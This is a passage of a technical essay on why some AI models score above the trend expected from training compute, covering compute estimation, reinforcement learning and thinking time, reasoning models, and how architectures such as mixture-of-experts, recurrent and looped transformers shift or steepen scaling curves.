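Both figures are realistic. The ECI has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimated the effect of compute by comparing models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama family, because the models in each generation share a training recipe. On the ECI's scale, tenfold more compute added 9 to 11 points on average, depending on which version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet anchors the scale. The slope is poorly known, though, and was 40% lower for Llama 3.1 than for Llama 2.

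In the illustration, the usual fivefold growth in compute accounts for 7 of the 14 points gained each year, and better methods account for the rest. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found a similar split in real data. Its central estimate is that a little over half of the yearly gain comes from better methods, but its estimates range from about a fifth to nine tenths.

What happens after the large run depends on how much compute later models get:

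| Compute of later models | Lead at release | Lead after 1 year | Lead after 2 years | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns to the old path | 7 | 0 | 0 | Outlier |
| Grows fivefold a year from the higher level | 7 | 7 | 7 | Level shift |
| Grows 25-fold a year | 7 | 14 | 21 | Slope change |

In the first row, an ordinary model released a year later uses as much compute as the large run and benefits from another year of better methods, so it falls on the old trend line.

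The case in the last row is hard to sustain. A developer can enlarge one run by using a bigger share of the company's chips or training for longer, but can't keep doing either indefinitely. After that, growth has to come from new chips, and Epoch's dashboard shows the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter growing only 2.5-fold a year. Leading companies can grow faster than this for a while by taking a larger share of the total. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. Once they hold a much larger share, their growth will depend more directly on total chip production, as Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* (2026) notes. If an unusually large run fully explains a high score, as it may for Claude Mythos Preview, an outlier or a level shift is therefore more likely than a lasting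 change of slope.

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, shows that a model can disappoint people and still be on the trend over compute. In November 2024, Understanding AI's *Are transformer-based foundation models running out of steam?* collected news reports that the model, then code-named Orion, had improved less than OpenAI's engineers expected, and suggested that returns to scale might be diminishing. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow later fitted a curve to eight Llama 3 models that Meta had released within eight months, and used it to predict the effect of the tenfold increase in pre-training compute from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5 did at least as well as predicted. But it came almost two years after GPT-4, and at fivefold growth a year, the compute used in the largest runs should have grown more than twentyfold in that time.

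The fivefold rate also describes the largest training runs, which do not always produce the best models. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) notes that most leading models of the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. Compute for these models therefore grew at most 1.6-fold a year, which adds 2 points a year in the illustration instead of 7. If the best models returned to fivefold growth in compute, they would improve 5 points a year faster than a trend fitted to those years, even if methods kept improving at the same pace.

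### How outsiders estimate training compute

Leading developers rarely publish the size of their training runs. Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes two main ways to work it out. One starts from the hardware:

compute = number of chips × training time × peak speed per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice, typically 30–50% in large runs. For example, OpenAI reported that its image model iGPT-L took about 2,500 chip-days to train on Nvidia's V100, which can do 125 trillion operations a second. At an assumed utilisation of 30%, the total is 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

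The other method uses the formula 6ND, where *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of training tokens. For Chinchilla, 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion gives 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. If a network sends each token through only some of its weights, *N* should include only the weights that a single token uses. Epoch prefers this method when the details are available, because it doesn't require a guess about utilisation.

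When developers disclose neither hardware nor data, Epoch sometimes estimates compute from benchmark scores, using a curve fitted to models whose compute is known. These estimates cannot be used to find models that score above the trend for their compute. If a developer has found a better method, the high score leads to a high estimate of compute, which puts the model back on the trend. Epoch warns analysts to exclude such estimates when they study the relationship between benchmarks and compute.

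Price and speed are weaker clues. A larger model needs more operations for each token, so it usually costs more and responds more slowly. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* (2025), for instance, infers from o1's much higher running costs that it is probably larger than R1, a comparable model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. But price also depends on the hardware and the developer's profit margin, and neither price nor speed depends on the amount of training data. Two models of equal size can cost the same to run even if one was trained on five times as many tokens, and therefore with five times the compute.

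Epoch rates each of its estimates by how wrong it could be. The last column of the table gives the 90% error in points, again at 10 points per tenfold increase in compute.

| Epoch's rating | True value within a factor of | Error in the expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 | ±5 points |
| Likely | 10 | ±10 points |
| Speculative | 31 | ±15 points |

Epoch's estimate of GPT-4's training compute is speculative because it relies on second-hand reports about the hardware and training time. An error of 15 points is more than a year of progress at the recent rate. Outsiders therefore need a confident compute estimate to confirm that a fivefold jump in compute explains a 7-point lead, and they don't have one for most leading models.

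It is also not always clear which compute to count. Developers can use a large model to write training data for a smaller one, and Epoch asks whether the smaller model's total should then include the compute used to train the large model.

### Pre-training, reinforcement learning and thinking time

A developer can use extra compute for pre-training, reinforcement learning, or thinking time. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems, an automatic grader scores the attempts, and the training algorithm makes successful approaches more likely. Thinking time is the compute a finished model uses to answer a question, mostly by writing out a long chain of reasoning. A trend over training compute does not include thinking time.

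Until late 2024, most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for everything after it. The compute used for reinforcement learning then grew quickly from this small base. OpenAI announced that o3 had used ten times as much training compute as o1, released four months earlier, and Epoch concluded that the figure almost certainly referred to reinforcement learning alone. Epoch estimates that reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1 used 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about 20% of the compute used to pre-train its base model. Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra achieved comparable scores with reinforcement learning that used less than 1% of its base model's pre-training compute, but it had first been trained on reasoning generated by DeepSeek-R1. A high score therefore doesn't reliably indicate how much reinforcement learning a model has had.

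In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord explains why this growth added so little to total training compute at first. The table sets pre-training compute at 1 and raises reinforcement learning compute tenfold with each row.

| Reinforcement learning | Total training compute | Growth in the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | – |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09× |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8× |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5× |

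Going from the first row to the second raises total compute by only 9%. On a chart of score against total compute, any improvement from that step looks like the result of a better method, although the developer got it by scaling up one part of training tenfold. By the last row, a tenfold increase in that part raises total compute nearly tenfold. xAI's launch presentation for Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that the company had already used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training.

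### Why thinking time can look like a better model

The same weights can produce very different scores depending on how much compute the model uses to reason. GPT-6 Astra, for example, gained 24 points on ARC-AGI-3's standard harness when its reasoning effort went from medium to maximum. An analyst who compares a new model at maximum effort with an old one at medium effort will mistake part of the gain from extra compute for greater ability.

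Even crude methods can use more compute to raise scores. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of solving each problem on a test, and a checker can recognise a correct answer. The same model scores about 10% with 10 independent attempts per problem and about 63% with 100. Charts of score against thinking time usually plot thinking time on a logarithmic axis, which can make both repeated guessing and skilled reasoning look like steady progress. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* makes this point about OpenAI's charts for o1. It guesses that o1 does better than brute force, but the published data provide little evidence either way.

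A fair comparison requires running each model at several compute budgets, plotting score against compute per task, and measuring the gap in score between the curves at the same compute. Measuring compute in tokens favours large models, because they use more operations per token. Prices also distort the comparison, because they include profit margins that differ between companies.

METR (2026) describes two simpler summaries. One is the score at which extra spending stops helping, but some models never plateau. The other is the lowest cost of reaching a chosen score, which is defined only for models that can reach that score.

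Models shouldn't be compared at equal cost per task if the tasks differ in length. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* recommends dividing the model's cost by the cost of paying a person to do the same task. Suppose people charge $100 an hour, an old model does a one-hour task for $5, and a new model does an eight-hour task for $40. The new model costs eight times as much, but its task is eight times as long, so both models cost 5% of the human price. Only a rise in that percentage would suggest that the improvement came from extra thinking time.

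METR has also begun to compare AI agents with human labour directly. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test in which six models tried to speed up a highly optimised program, with up to $10,000 to spend per run. METR estimated that each 1% gain in speed would take human experts about $2,500 of working time, though it considers this figure very uncertain. People overtook the models at spending levels from $0 to $3,300.

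### What made reasoning models better

The reasoning models of late 2024 combined a new training method with more compute for reinforcement learning and far more thinking time. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) estimates that the extra reinforcement learning most likely added less than 20% to the training compute of their base models. If a tenfold increase in training compute adds 10 points, a 20% increase would add less than 1 point.

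Epoch expressed the improvement as a compute-equivalent gain. It fitted an S-shaped curve relating pre-training compute to benchmark score for OpenAI's GPT models, and used the curve to estimate how much compute a GPT model would need to match o1's score. It then divided that amount by the compute of GPT-4o, o1's probable base model. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the gain was a factor of about 9. Across three benchmarks and several pairs of models, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10.

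The ECI gives a similar figure for o1, which scored 142.7 in December 2024. That was about 8 points above the line for other models, which corresponds to a gain of about 6. Epoch's own estimate relies on guesses about which base models OpenAI used. It also ignores other improvements to pre-training, which could make the gain from reasoning look smaller than it was.

The improvement was uneven. About 10% of the benchmarks in Epoch's collection showed essentially none, and GeoBench, where models guess where a photograph was taken, showed little. Scores rose much more in mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. A larger pre-training run would probably have raised scores more evenly, so the unevenness also suggests that the training method mattered.

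The share of the gain that came from longer thinking is disputed. Epoch compared Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer with or without extended thinking. Epoch attributed roughly half the gain to reasoning training and half to thinking time. But even without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

*Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (Ord, 2025) compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at the same number of tokens. Ord drew a line through Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores at different thinking budgets and extended it to the number of tokens that Claude 3.5 Sonnet used. He attributed the gap between the models at that point to reinforcement learning, and the rest of the improvement to longer thinking.

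| Benchmark | Gain at equal tokens | Gain from longer thinking | Share from longer thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Ord says that reinforcement learning taught the newer model to make productive use of chains of reasoning up to 30 times as long, so these percentages don't mean that the older model could have made most of the gain just by writing more. Because the training and the thinking time depended on each other, any division of the gain between them is partly arbitrary. To measure the interaction, a researcher would also need to give the older model 30 times as many tokens. The analysis covers only one pair of models and rests on the assumption that one was the base of the other.

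GPT-5 is further evidence that total training compute was not the main cause. Epoch thinks it probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, yet it performed better on many useful tasks. In Epoch's rough illustration, a developer who had spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could use the new techniques to match that result with $20 million of pre-training and the same post-training budget.

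### Faster progress without faster growth in compute

A one-off gain would explain why the first reasoning models were ahead, but not why later ones improved faster. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, provide a way to test whether compute could be the reason. They assume that the time horizon *h* depends on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by a factor for better algorithms. Because time horizons and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, they derive that the relationship must be a power law:

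h = K · (A · C)^γ

Here *C* is training compute, *A* is a multiplier for better algorithms, and *K* and γ are constants. The derivation also assumes that algorithms improve through experiments, so in the long run the growth rate of *A* is a fixed multiple *m* of the growth rate of experimental compute. If training and experimental compute both grow at a rate *g*, the time horizon grows at the rate γ(1 + m)g. Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of the time horizon. The model leaves out the possibility that AI systems themselves speed up research.

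Within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, the logarithm of the time horizon rose roughly in line with the logarithm of training compute. Whitfill and colleagues considered the evidence limited because it came from two families and the trend levelled off somewhat at the top.

Under this model, doubling the growth rate of the time horizon requires doubling the growth rate of compute, for example from fivefold to 25-fold a year. But according to *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on METR's 2026 update, the time horizon's doubling time roughly halved while compute costs did not start to rise any faster. After two years at the new pace, time horizons would be about ten times longer than the old trend predicted, equal to two extra years of progress at the old pace. The post concludes that AI capabilities depend less on training compute than people had believed.

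The argument is convincing for total training compute but weaker for compute in general, because the compute used for reinforcement learning was growing far faster than the total. The new method and its rapid scaling arrived together, so the time-horizon data cannot be used to separate their effects.

Rising spending on thinking time is another possible cause. Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, notes that METR's charts omit the cost of running the models, and argues that hourly costs may be rising exponentially. In a reply based on METR's data, Redwood Research found that successive frontier models had not become more expensive relative to human labour at their 50% time horizons. When it capped spending on each task at 1/32 of the human cost, time horizons still doubled about every three months. This is good evidence that thinking time did not drive the continuing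 trend. It is also compatible with Ord's finding about the first reasoning models, since longer thinking could account for most of the initial jump on mathematics tests while later models improved at a constant relative cost.

If rapid growth in reinforcement learning drove the faster trend, progress should slow once reinforcement learning makes up a large part of training. Epoch predicted in May 2025 that this growth could slow to the overall rate of about fourfold a year within a year or so, and *METR Time Horizons* predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. The ECI does not clearly show a slowdown so far. In November 2026, Epoch still described the frontier since the first reasoning models as a straight line rising 14 points a year.

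## How a new architecture shifts or steepens a scaling curve

A new architecture can put a model above the compute trend even if its developer uses no more compute than before. It can lower the whole curve of loss against compute, make the curve steeper, or do both. A lower curve reduces the compute needed to reach a given loss by the same percentage for small and large models, while a steeper one reduces it by a larger percentage as models grow.

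### Offset and exponent

With *a* for the scaling exponent (γ in the earlier formula) and *A* for the constant *K*, the power law for reducible loss is

L − E = A · C^(−a)

The offset *A* sets the height of the line on logarithmic axes. The floor *E* depends on how predictable the text is, so it should be the same for every architecture.

Suppose a new architecture lowers the offset from *A* to *A′* and leaves the exponent alone. The old architecture reaches the same loss when

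A · C_old^(−a) = A′ · C_new^(−a)

Solving for the ratio of the two budgets gives the compute-equivalent gain:

C_old / C_new = (A/A′)^(1/a)

The right-hand side does not contain *C*, so the gain is the same at every scale. Because *a* is small, a small cut in *A* can produce a large gain. If *a* = 0.05, cutting *A* by 5% gives a gain of (1/0.95)^20, or about 2.8.

Now suppose the exponent rises from *a* to *a′*. The two lines cross at one level of compute. If the new model uses *x* times that much, its reducible loss is x^(−a′) times the value at the crossing point. The old architecture needs *y* times the crossing compute to match it, where y^(−a) = x^(−a′). So y = x^(a′/a), and

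gain = y/x = x^(a′/a − 1)

Raising the exponent from 0.050 to 0.055 makes the gain x^0.1:

| New model's compute, relative to the crossing point | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| 1/1,000 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 2 |
| 1,000,000 | 4 |

A gain of 0.5 means that the new architecture needs twice as much compute as the old one.

The exponent of 0.05 comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), which fitted a power law to the loss without subtracting a floor. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys later measurements and finds similar values for such fits. Subtracting the floor makes the exponent larger. With the refitted Chinchilla curve's exponent of 0.178, a 5% cut in *A* is equivalent to only a 1.3-fold increase in compute. A claim that an architecture "lowers loss by 5%" therefore means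 little unless the reader knows whether the loss includes the floor.

An architecture with a constant compute-equivalent gain lowers the loss by less as compute grows. On the refitted Chinchilla curve, a 5% cut in reducible loss is about 0.055 at 10¹⁹ FLOP but only 0.011 at 10²³. Someone reading a chart of loss might conclude that the architecture was losing its advantage. Plotting the compute-equivalent gain against compute avoids this mistake, because a flat line means a better offset and a rising line means a better exponent.

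### Curves that cross

An architecture with a higher offset and a larger exponent outperforms the old one only in large enough runs. Suppose the new architecture's reducible loss is 3% higher at 10²⁰ FLOP, and the exponents are again 0.055 for the new architecture and 0.050 for the old. The new architecture catches up after compute grows by a factor of 1.03^(1/0.005), or about 370, to 3.7 × 10²² FLOP. A developer who compared the two only at 10²⁰ FLOP would probably reject the new one, because it needs 1.8 times as much compute to reach the same loss there.

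The crossing point is very hard to forecast. If the exponents differ by 0.004 instead of 0.005, catching up takes about 1,600 times the compute, but if they differ by 0.006, it takes about 140 times.

One likely reason scaling curves cross is that some architectures have useful assumptions built in. A convolution, for example, combines each token with its neighbours, which suits text because nearby words usually matter most. This helps a small model, which then doesn't have to learn the pattern, but the restriction to neighbours limits a large model that could have learned it anyway.

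Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, looked for such effects by training more than 100 models, with 15 million to 40 billion weights, across ten architectures. The table gives the pre-training loss for four of the architectures. The transformers in the four columns have 16 million, 223 million, 738 million and 2.9 billion weights.

| Architecture | Tiny | Base | Large | XL |
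|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2.47 | 1.75 | 1.61 | 1.49 |
| Evolved Transformer | 2.45 | 1.79 | 1.62 | 1.55 |
| Lightweight convolutions | 2.50 | 1.95 | 1.76 | 1.75 |
| Performer | 2.88 | 2.23 | 2.16 | – |

The Evolved Transformer, a design found by automated search, was slightly ahead of the transformer at the smallest size and clearly behind it at the largest, although it used about 10% more compute at both. Lightweight convolutions were almost level with the transformer at the smallest size but fell far behind as size increased. Performer, which replaces attention with a cheaper approximation, was already behind at the smallest size and improved by only 3% from Base to Large, compared with 8% for the transformer.

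In Tay and colleagues' comparison, the ordinary transformer had the steepest fitted line of loss against compute, though some variants had lower losses at particular sizes. The slopes are only a rough guide to the exponents, because straight lines ignore the floor below which loss can't fall. The Switch Transformer, a mixture-of-experts model, had less than half the transformer's slope. The researchers warned that they had scaled its largest version badly, so that slope is misleading.

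### From LSTMs to transformers

The best-documented change of exponent is the one that made transformers dominant. Before them, many language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read text one token at a time and carry forward a memory of fixed size. A transformer uses attention to access any earlier token in its input directly. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues found that LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as transformers of the same size, but predicted later tokens less well.

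In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured the difference in compute. They trained LSTMs and transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million weights and found scaling exponents of 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for a modern transformer. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to bring the loss down to 3.4 above the floor, and 29 times as much to bring it down to 2.5 above. They extrapolated a factor of about 77 for the training runs of 2017.

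The offset favours the LSTM, but this makes no practical difference because the two fitted lines, extended backwards, cross near 10¹³ FLOP, about a thousandth of the smallest compute in the fit.

Gundlach and colleagues also built a "retro" transformer by reversing four later improvements, including the method of encoding word positions. Its exponent was 0.089, close enough to 0.093 that they treated those improvements as changes in offset. Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for 2023, they attribute most of the progress since LSTMs to the change of architecture and the later correction of Kaplan's advice on model size. They estimate a total gain of 3,360-fold over the LSTM, but changing the gap between the exponents by a quarter moves that figure to between 485 and 35,860. Large LSTMs may also have been tuned less carefully than transformers.

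An earlier statistical study of published models, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), found that changes in the scaling exponents had contributed almost nothing to progress. But the largest compute budgets rose steadily over the years it covered, so a gain that grew with compute would have looked like one that grew with time.

Any estimate of yearly algorithmic progress may partly reflect growth in compute rather than a stream of new methods. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last but otherwise identical. Their efficiency improves by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but not at all relative to an ordinary transformer, assuming mixture-of-experts models have a constant twofold advantage. The 63% comes entirely from using an old invention at larger scale.

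### Mixture-of-experts models

The assumption of a constant twofold advantage is probably wrong. In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers contain a set of parallel subnetworks, called experts, and a small router that sends each token to a few of them. Each token uses only a fraction of the model's weights, so the model gains capacity without a matching rise in compute.

*Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) measured how many times as much compute a dense model, which uses all its weights on every token, needs to match a mixture-of-experts model. This ratio was larger when a smaller share of the weights was active, and it grew as a power of training compute. A formula fitted to configurations with ratios below 6 accurately predicted larger ones. At 10²² FLOP with 3.1% of the weights active, the formula predicts a ratio of more than 7.

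*Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) cites a test of a similar size. A model with 17.5 billion weights, 0.85 billion of them active for each token, matched a dense model with 6.1 billion weights using less than a seventh of the compute. The evidence suggests a better offset, which depends mainly on the share of active weights, and a better exponent.

### The return of recurrent networks

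Newer recurrent networks, including state-space models, keep the LSTM's fixed-size memory but are much better suited to large-scale training. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compares transformers with xLSTM, a modernised LSTM. It covers xLSTM models with 80 million to 7 billion weights, trained on 2 billion to 2 trillion tokens, and finds that xLSTM consistently reaches a lower loss than transformers for the same compute. Either a lower offset or a larger exponent could produce this gain.

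*Olmo Hybrid* (2026) reports differences in offset between the scaling curves of a transformer, a linear recurrent network and a hybrid that combines recurrence with attention. For budgets from 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOP, the recurrent network's fitted loss is 0.02 to 0.05 below the transformer's, and the hybrid's is lower still. In the Chinchilla formula, the recurrent network had a better constant for weights than the hybrid but a worse one for data.

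At first the hybrid also seemed to have a lower floor. When the researchers held the exponents fixed, the transformer's floor was lower, at 1.569 compared with 1.597 for the hybrid, though the uncertainty intervals overlapped. They concluded that the hybrid's lower floor had probably been an artefact of the fit. Yet the original curves explained at least 99.8% of the variation in loss for all three architectures. An excellent fit can therefore establish that one architecture is better without showing which constant changed.

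### Looping through the same layers

A looped transformer sends each token through the same block of layers several times. This makes the network deeper without adding weights, but each extra pass uses as much compute as new layers would. *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026) describes looping as a way to improve quality by using more compute with the same number of weights, and mixture-of-experts as a way to improve it by adding weights at fixed compute.

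Whether looping helps depends on what the researchers hold fixed. *Parcae* (2026) fixed the number of weights and found that the best number of loops grew roughly as C^0.40, where C is compute, so ten times the compute called for about 2.5 times as many loops. But a developer with ten times the compute could usually build a larger model instead. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026) fixed the depth, so looped and ordinary models used about the same compute per token, and the looped models performed worse. Running a block *r* times was equivalent to only about r^0.46 separate blocks, or about 1.4 blocks for two passes.

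The looped models in that comparison had fewer weights. *SMELT* (2026), a study from Tsinghua University and ByteDance, removed this disadvantage by using mixture-of-experts models. Its design runs the middle half of the layers twice, makes each layer narrower to offset the compute used by the extra pass, and adds experts to replace the weights lost by narrowing. The looped and unlooped models then closely match in compute per token, total weights and the memory needed to store earlier tokens.

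The researchers trained 16 matched pairs of models, with and without looping, with up to 54 billion non-embedding weights, and fitted a separate scaling law to each architecture. The exponent was 0.250 with looping and 0.237 without. At 10²⁰ FLOP, looping saved 6.8% to 10.0% of the compute, depending on how many weights were active, and at 10²¹ it saved 14.7% to 18.0%. Extrapolating to 10²² gives savings of about 20% to 24%, but two of the three uncertainty intervals extend to zero.

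The data terms of the two fitted laws also cross. The looped model's data term has a larger constant and a larger exponent, so limited training data adds more to its loss than to the other model's below about 16 billion tokens, and less above that.

Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, separated several changes that looped models usually combine. One is a "boundary operator", which rescales the signal between blocks of layers and adds back an earlier representation of the input. Another is model growth, in which training starts with a shallow network and adds depth partway through. Growth straddles the line between architecture and training recipe. They trained each variant over a range of budgets and measured its gain over a standard transformer:

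| Variant | Gain at 10¹⁸ FLOP | Gain at 10²⁰ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| More layers, no other change | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| Boundary operator | 1.12 | 1.25 |
| More layers and boundary operator | 1.19 | 1.34 |
| More layers, boundary operator and growth | 1.30 | 1.55 |

Extra depth changed only the offset, while the other two changes also raised the exponent. Giving each pass its own weights, instead of reusing one set, lowered only the offset, so looping itself did not steepen the curve.

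Chen and colleagues think the boundary operator's advantage grows with scale because standard transformers waste depth. Later layers tend to change the prediction less and less, and a network may not need all its layers early in training. The best model for a larger compute budget is deeper, so the waste and the benefit of removing it both grow. One of their experiments supports this explanation, since the advantage stopped growing when they made models wider but not deeper.

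They also trained a model with 7.4 billion weights on 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, eight times the compute of the largest run in the fit. Its loss was 0.03 lower than forecast. This error was in the favourable direction but not small, because on the refitted Chinchilla curve, the gain of 1.8 that their laws imply at this budget would lower the loss by only about 0.05. The run is good evidence that the method still works at that scale, but weaker evidence about the exact slope.

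### How much the exponent can change

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that architecture hardly affects the exponents. In their theory, general features of these networks produce three loss terms, which shrink as 1/D^(1/3) with data D, as 1/width and as 1/depth. At the best balance of width and depth, the last two combine into a term that shrinks as 1/N^(1/3), where N is the parameter count. The compute exponent is then 1/6, or 0.167, close to the 0.178 of the Chinchilla refit. On this account, new architectures and data change only the offset, unless they alter the underlying mechanisms.

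The next table compares the measured changes in exponent. For the boundary operator and model growth, the rise is inferred from how much their gains increased between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ FLOP. The last column shows how many times larger the gain would become if compute rose a thousandfold.

| Change | Rise in exponent | Growth in the gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to modern transformer | 39% | 15 |
| Looping in *SMELT* | 5.5% | 1.5 |
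| Retro to modern transformer | 4.5% | 1.4 |
| Model growth with boundary operator | 4% | 1.3 |
| Boundary operator alone | 2% | 1.2 |

Chen and colleagues present a 4% rise in the scaling exponent as a discovery, although Gundlach and colleagues treat a 4.5% rise as no real change. Chen's team has better grounds for its claim because it tuned each architecture separately and used larger models. But it fitted its curves over only a hundredfold range of compute, which is too narrow to distinguish a larger exponent from an offset that improves for a while. Liu and Gore may therefore be nearly right that the exponent stays fixed across variations on the transformer. The switch from LSTMs to transformers is harder to reconcile with a fixed exponent, although the models in that comparison were tiny.

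Exponents from different studies are not comparable. The ordinary transformer's exponent is 0.093 in Gundlach's experiments and 0.178 in the Chinchilla refit, because the studies differ in their data, tokens and model sizes. A gap of a few percent between two architectures' exponents is meaningful only when both were tested with the same data, tokens and model sizes.

These figures limit how much a new architecture could speed up progress over time. In the earlier illustration, fivefold yearly growth in compute adds 7 points a year to an index, and a 10% higher exponent would raise that to 7.7. An architecture would have to more than double the exponent, far more than any measured change, to speed up the whole trend by 8 points a year, which is the difference between reasoning models and others on the ECI. But a better offset can easily produce a visible level shift. A sevenfold gain, like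 the one for mixture-of-experts models, is worth 8.5 points, though developers have used such models for years and the trend already includes much of that gain.

### Tasks that depend on the architecture

Average loss can also hide a large difference between architectures. Among the smallest models Tay and colleagues tested, a network built on dynamic convolutions had a pre-training loss of 2.46, slightly better than the transformer's 2.47. After further training on specific tasks, it scored 30.2 on SQuAD, which tests how well a model answers questions about a passage, while the transformer scored 73.6. The model has to compare each question with a passage that may be far away in the input, and convolutions are poorly suited to that.

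Another such skill is *state tracking*, working out the current state of something from a long series of changes. In one example, five cups stand in a row, each instruction in a list rearranges them, and the task is to give their final order. *M²RNN* (2026) notes that following the moves of a chess game and working out what a program does are at least as hard as this puzzle.

Some tracking problems have a shortcut. To tell whether a switch is on after a thousand possible flips, a network only has to count the flips, because their order doesn't matter. Order matters with the cups, but a network can still save time by combining the instructions in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on. Sixteen instructions take four rounds and thirty-two take five, so the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the length, while a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

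*Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) sets out a theoretical limit that rests on two proofs and a conjecture. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2023 that a transformer of fixed depth and limited numerical precision can compute only what TC⁰ circuits can, and these circuits have a fixed depth however long the input is. Barrington proved in 1989 that tracking five objects through a list of rearrangements is among the hardest problems in NC¹, a class whose circuits may grow deeper with the logarithm of the input's length. So if TC⁰ circuits could solve the five-cup puzzle at every length, they could solve everything in NC¹. The standard conjecture is that they cannot. If it is true, no such transformer can track five cups through arbitrarily long lists in a single pass.

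Some recurrent networks, including the state-space models S4 and Mamba, have the same limit, so recurrence alone does not remove it. But *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (2026) reports that newer linear recurrent networks solve a closely related puzzle almost perfectly.

*Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026) tested the prediction on lists of 1 to 16 rearrangements of five objects. An ordinary transformer solved lists of up to 6. It did no better than guessing on lists of 12 or more, even with eight times the training budget. A second model, which had the same depth but passed its internal state forward from each position to the next, solved every length from 1 to 16.

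This matches the theory, but the theory doesn't require a transformer to fail at 12 rearrangements. Combining twelve rearrangements in pairs takes four rounds, and combining a million takes twenty, so a deep enough transformer could in principle handle very long lists. The model may fail at 12 partly because such a solution is hard to find through training. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* notes that models often learn shortcuts that work at the lengths seen in training but fail at longer ones.

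*Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) turned the puzzle into computer code that rearranges variables and occasionally prints their values. Transformers still failed, while suitable linear recurrent networks did very well. But when the code did not fully reveal each change, linear networks could do worse than nonlinear ones. Ordinary text is harder in some ways, because new people and objects keep appearing.

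A new architecture could master a task such as tracking five cups with almost no effect on average loss. Suppose one token in a thousand depends on that task. A model that guesses assigns the right answer a probability of 1/5, for a loss of 1.61 on that token, and a model that tracks the cups perfectly has a loss of zero. The average loss falls by 0.0016, less than a tenth of one percent, while the score on the task rises from 20% to 100%. On the refitted Chinchilla curve at 10²³ FLOP, the same fall in loss would take about 4% more compute, a difference far too small to detect with a scaling forecast.

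The effect appears in milder form in looped models. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* describes a pattern in earlier comparisons at equal compute, where looped models had higher loss and did worse on factual knowledge than non-looped models, but matched or beat them on reasoning. In *SMELT*, looped models improved on benchmarks by more than their lower loss predicted. Architecture is therefore another possible reason for a score far above the usual curve of benchmark score against loss.

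Transformers can also get around the limit by writing down the order of the cups after each instruction. Each written step becomes input for the next, so sequential work grows with the length of the answer. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) cites proofs that transformers with only one or two layers can solve the puzzle this way. A sudden success at state tracking could therefore come from longer reasoning instead of a new architecture. To tell the two apart, a researcher can give the model steadily longer lists of instructions and require it to answer immediately. If accuracy stays high on lists much longer than ordinary transformers can handle, a change in architecture becomes a much more likely explanation.

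## Retraining models under control to separate the causes

The surest way to find out why a model scores above its trend is to train new models that differ in only one thing at a time.

### Comparing whole curves

The strongest test of a new architecture is to train it and the old one at several levels of compute, with the same data and evaluation, and compare their scaling curves. A single pair of models gives the gap at only one scale, but the curves also show whether the gap grows with compute, which distinguishes a better offset from a better exponent.

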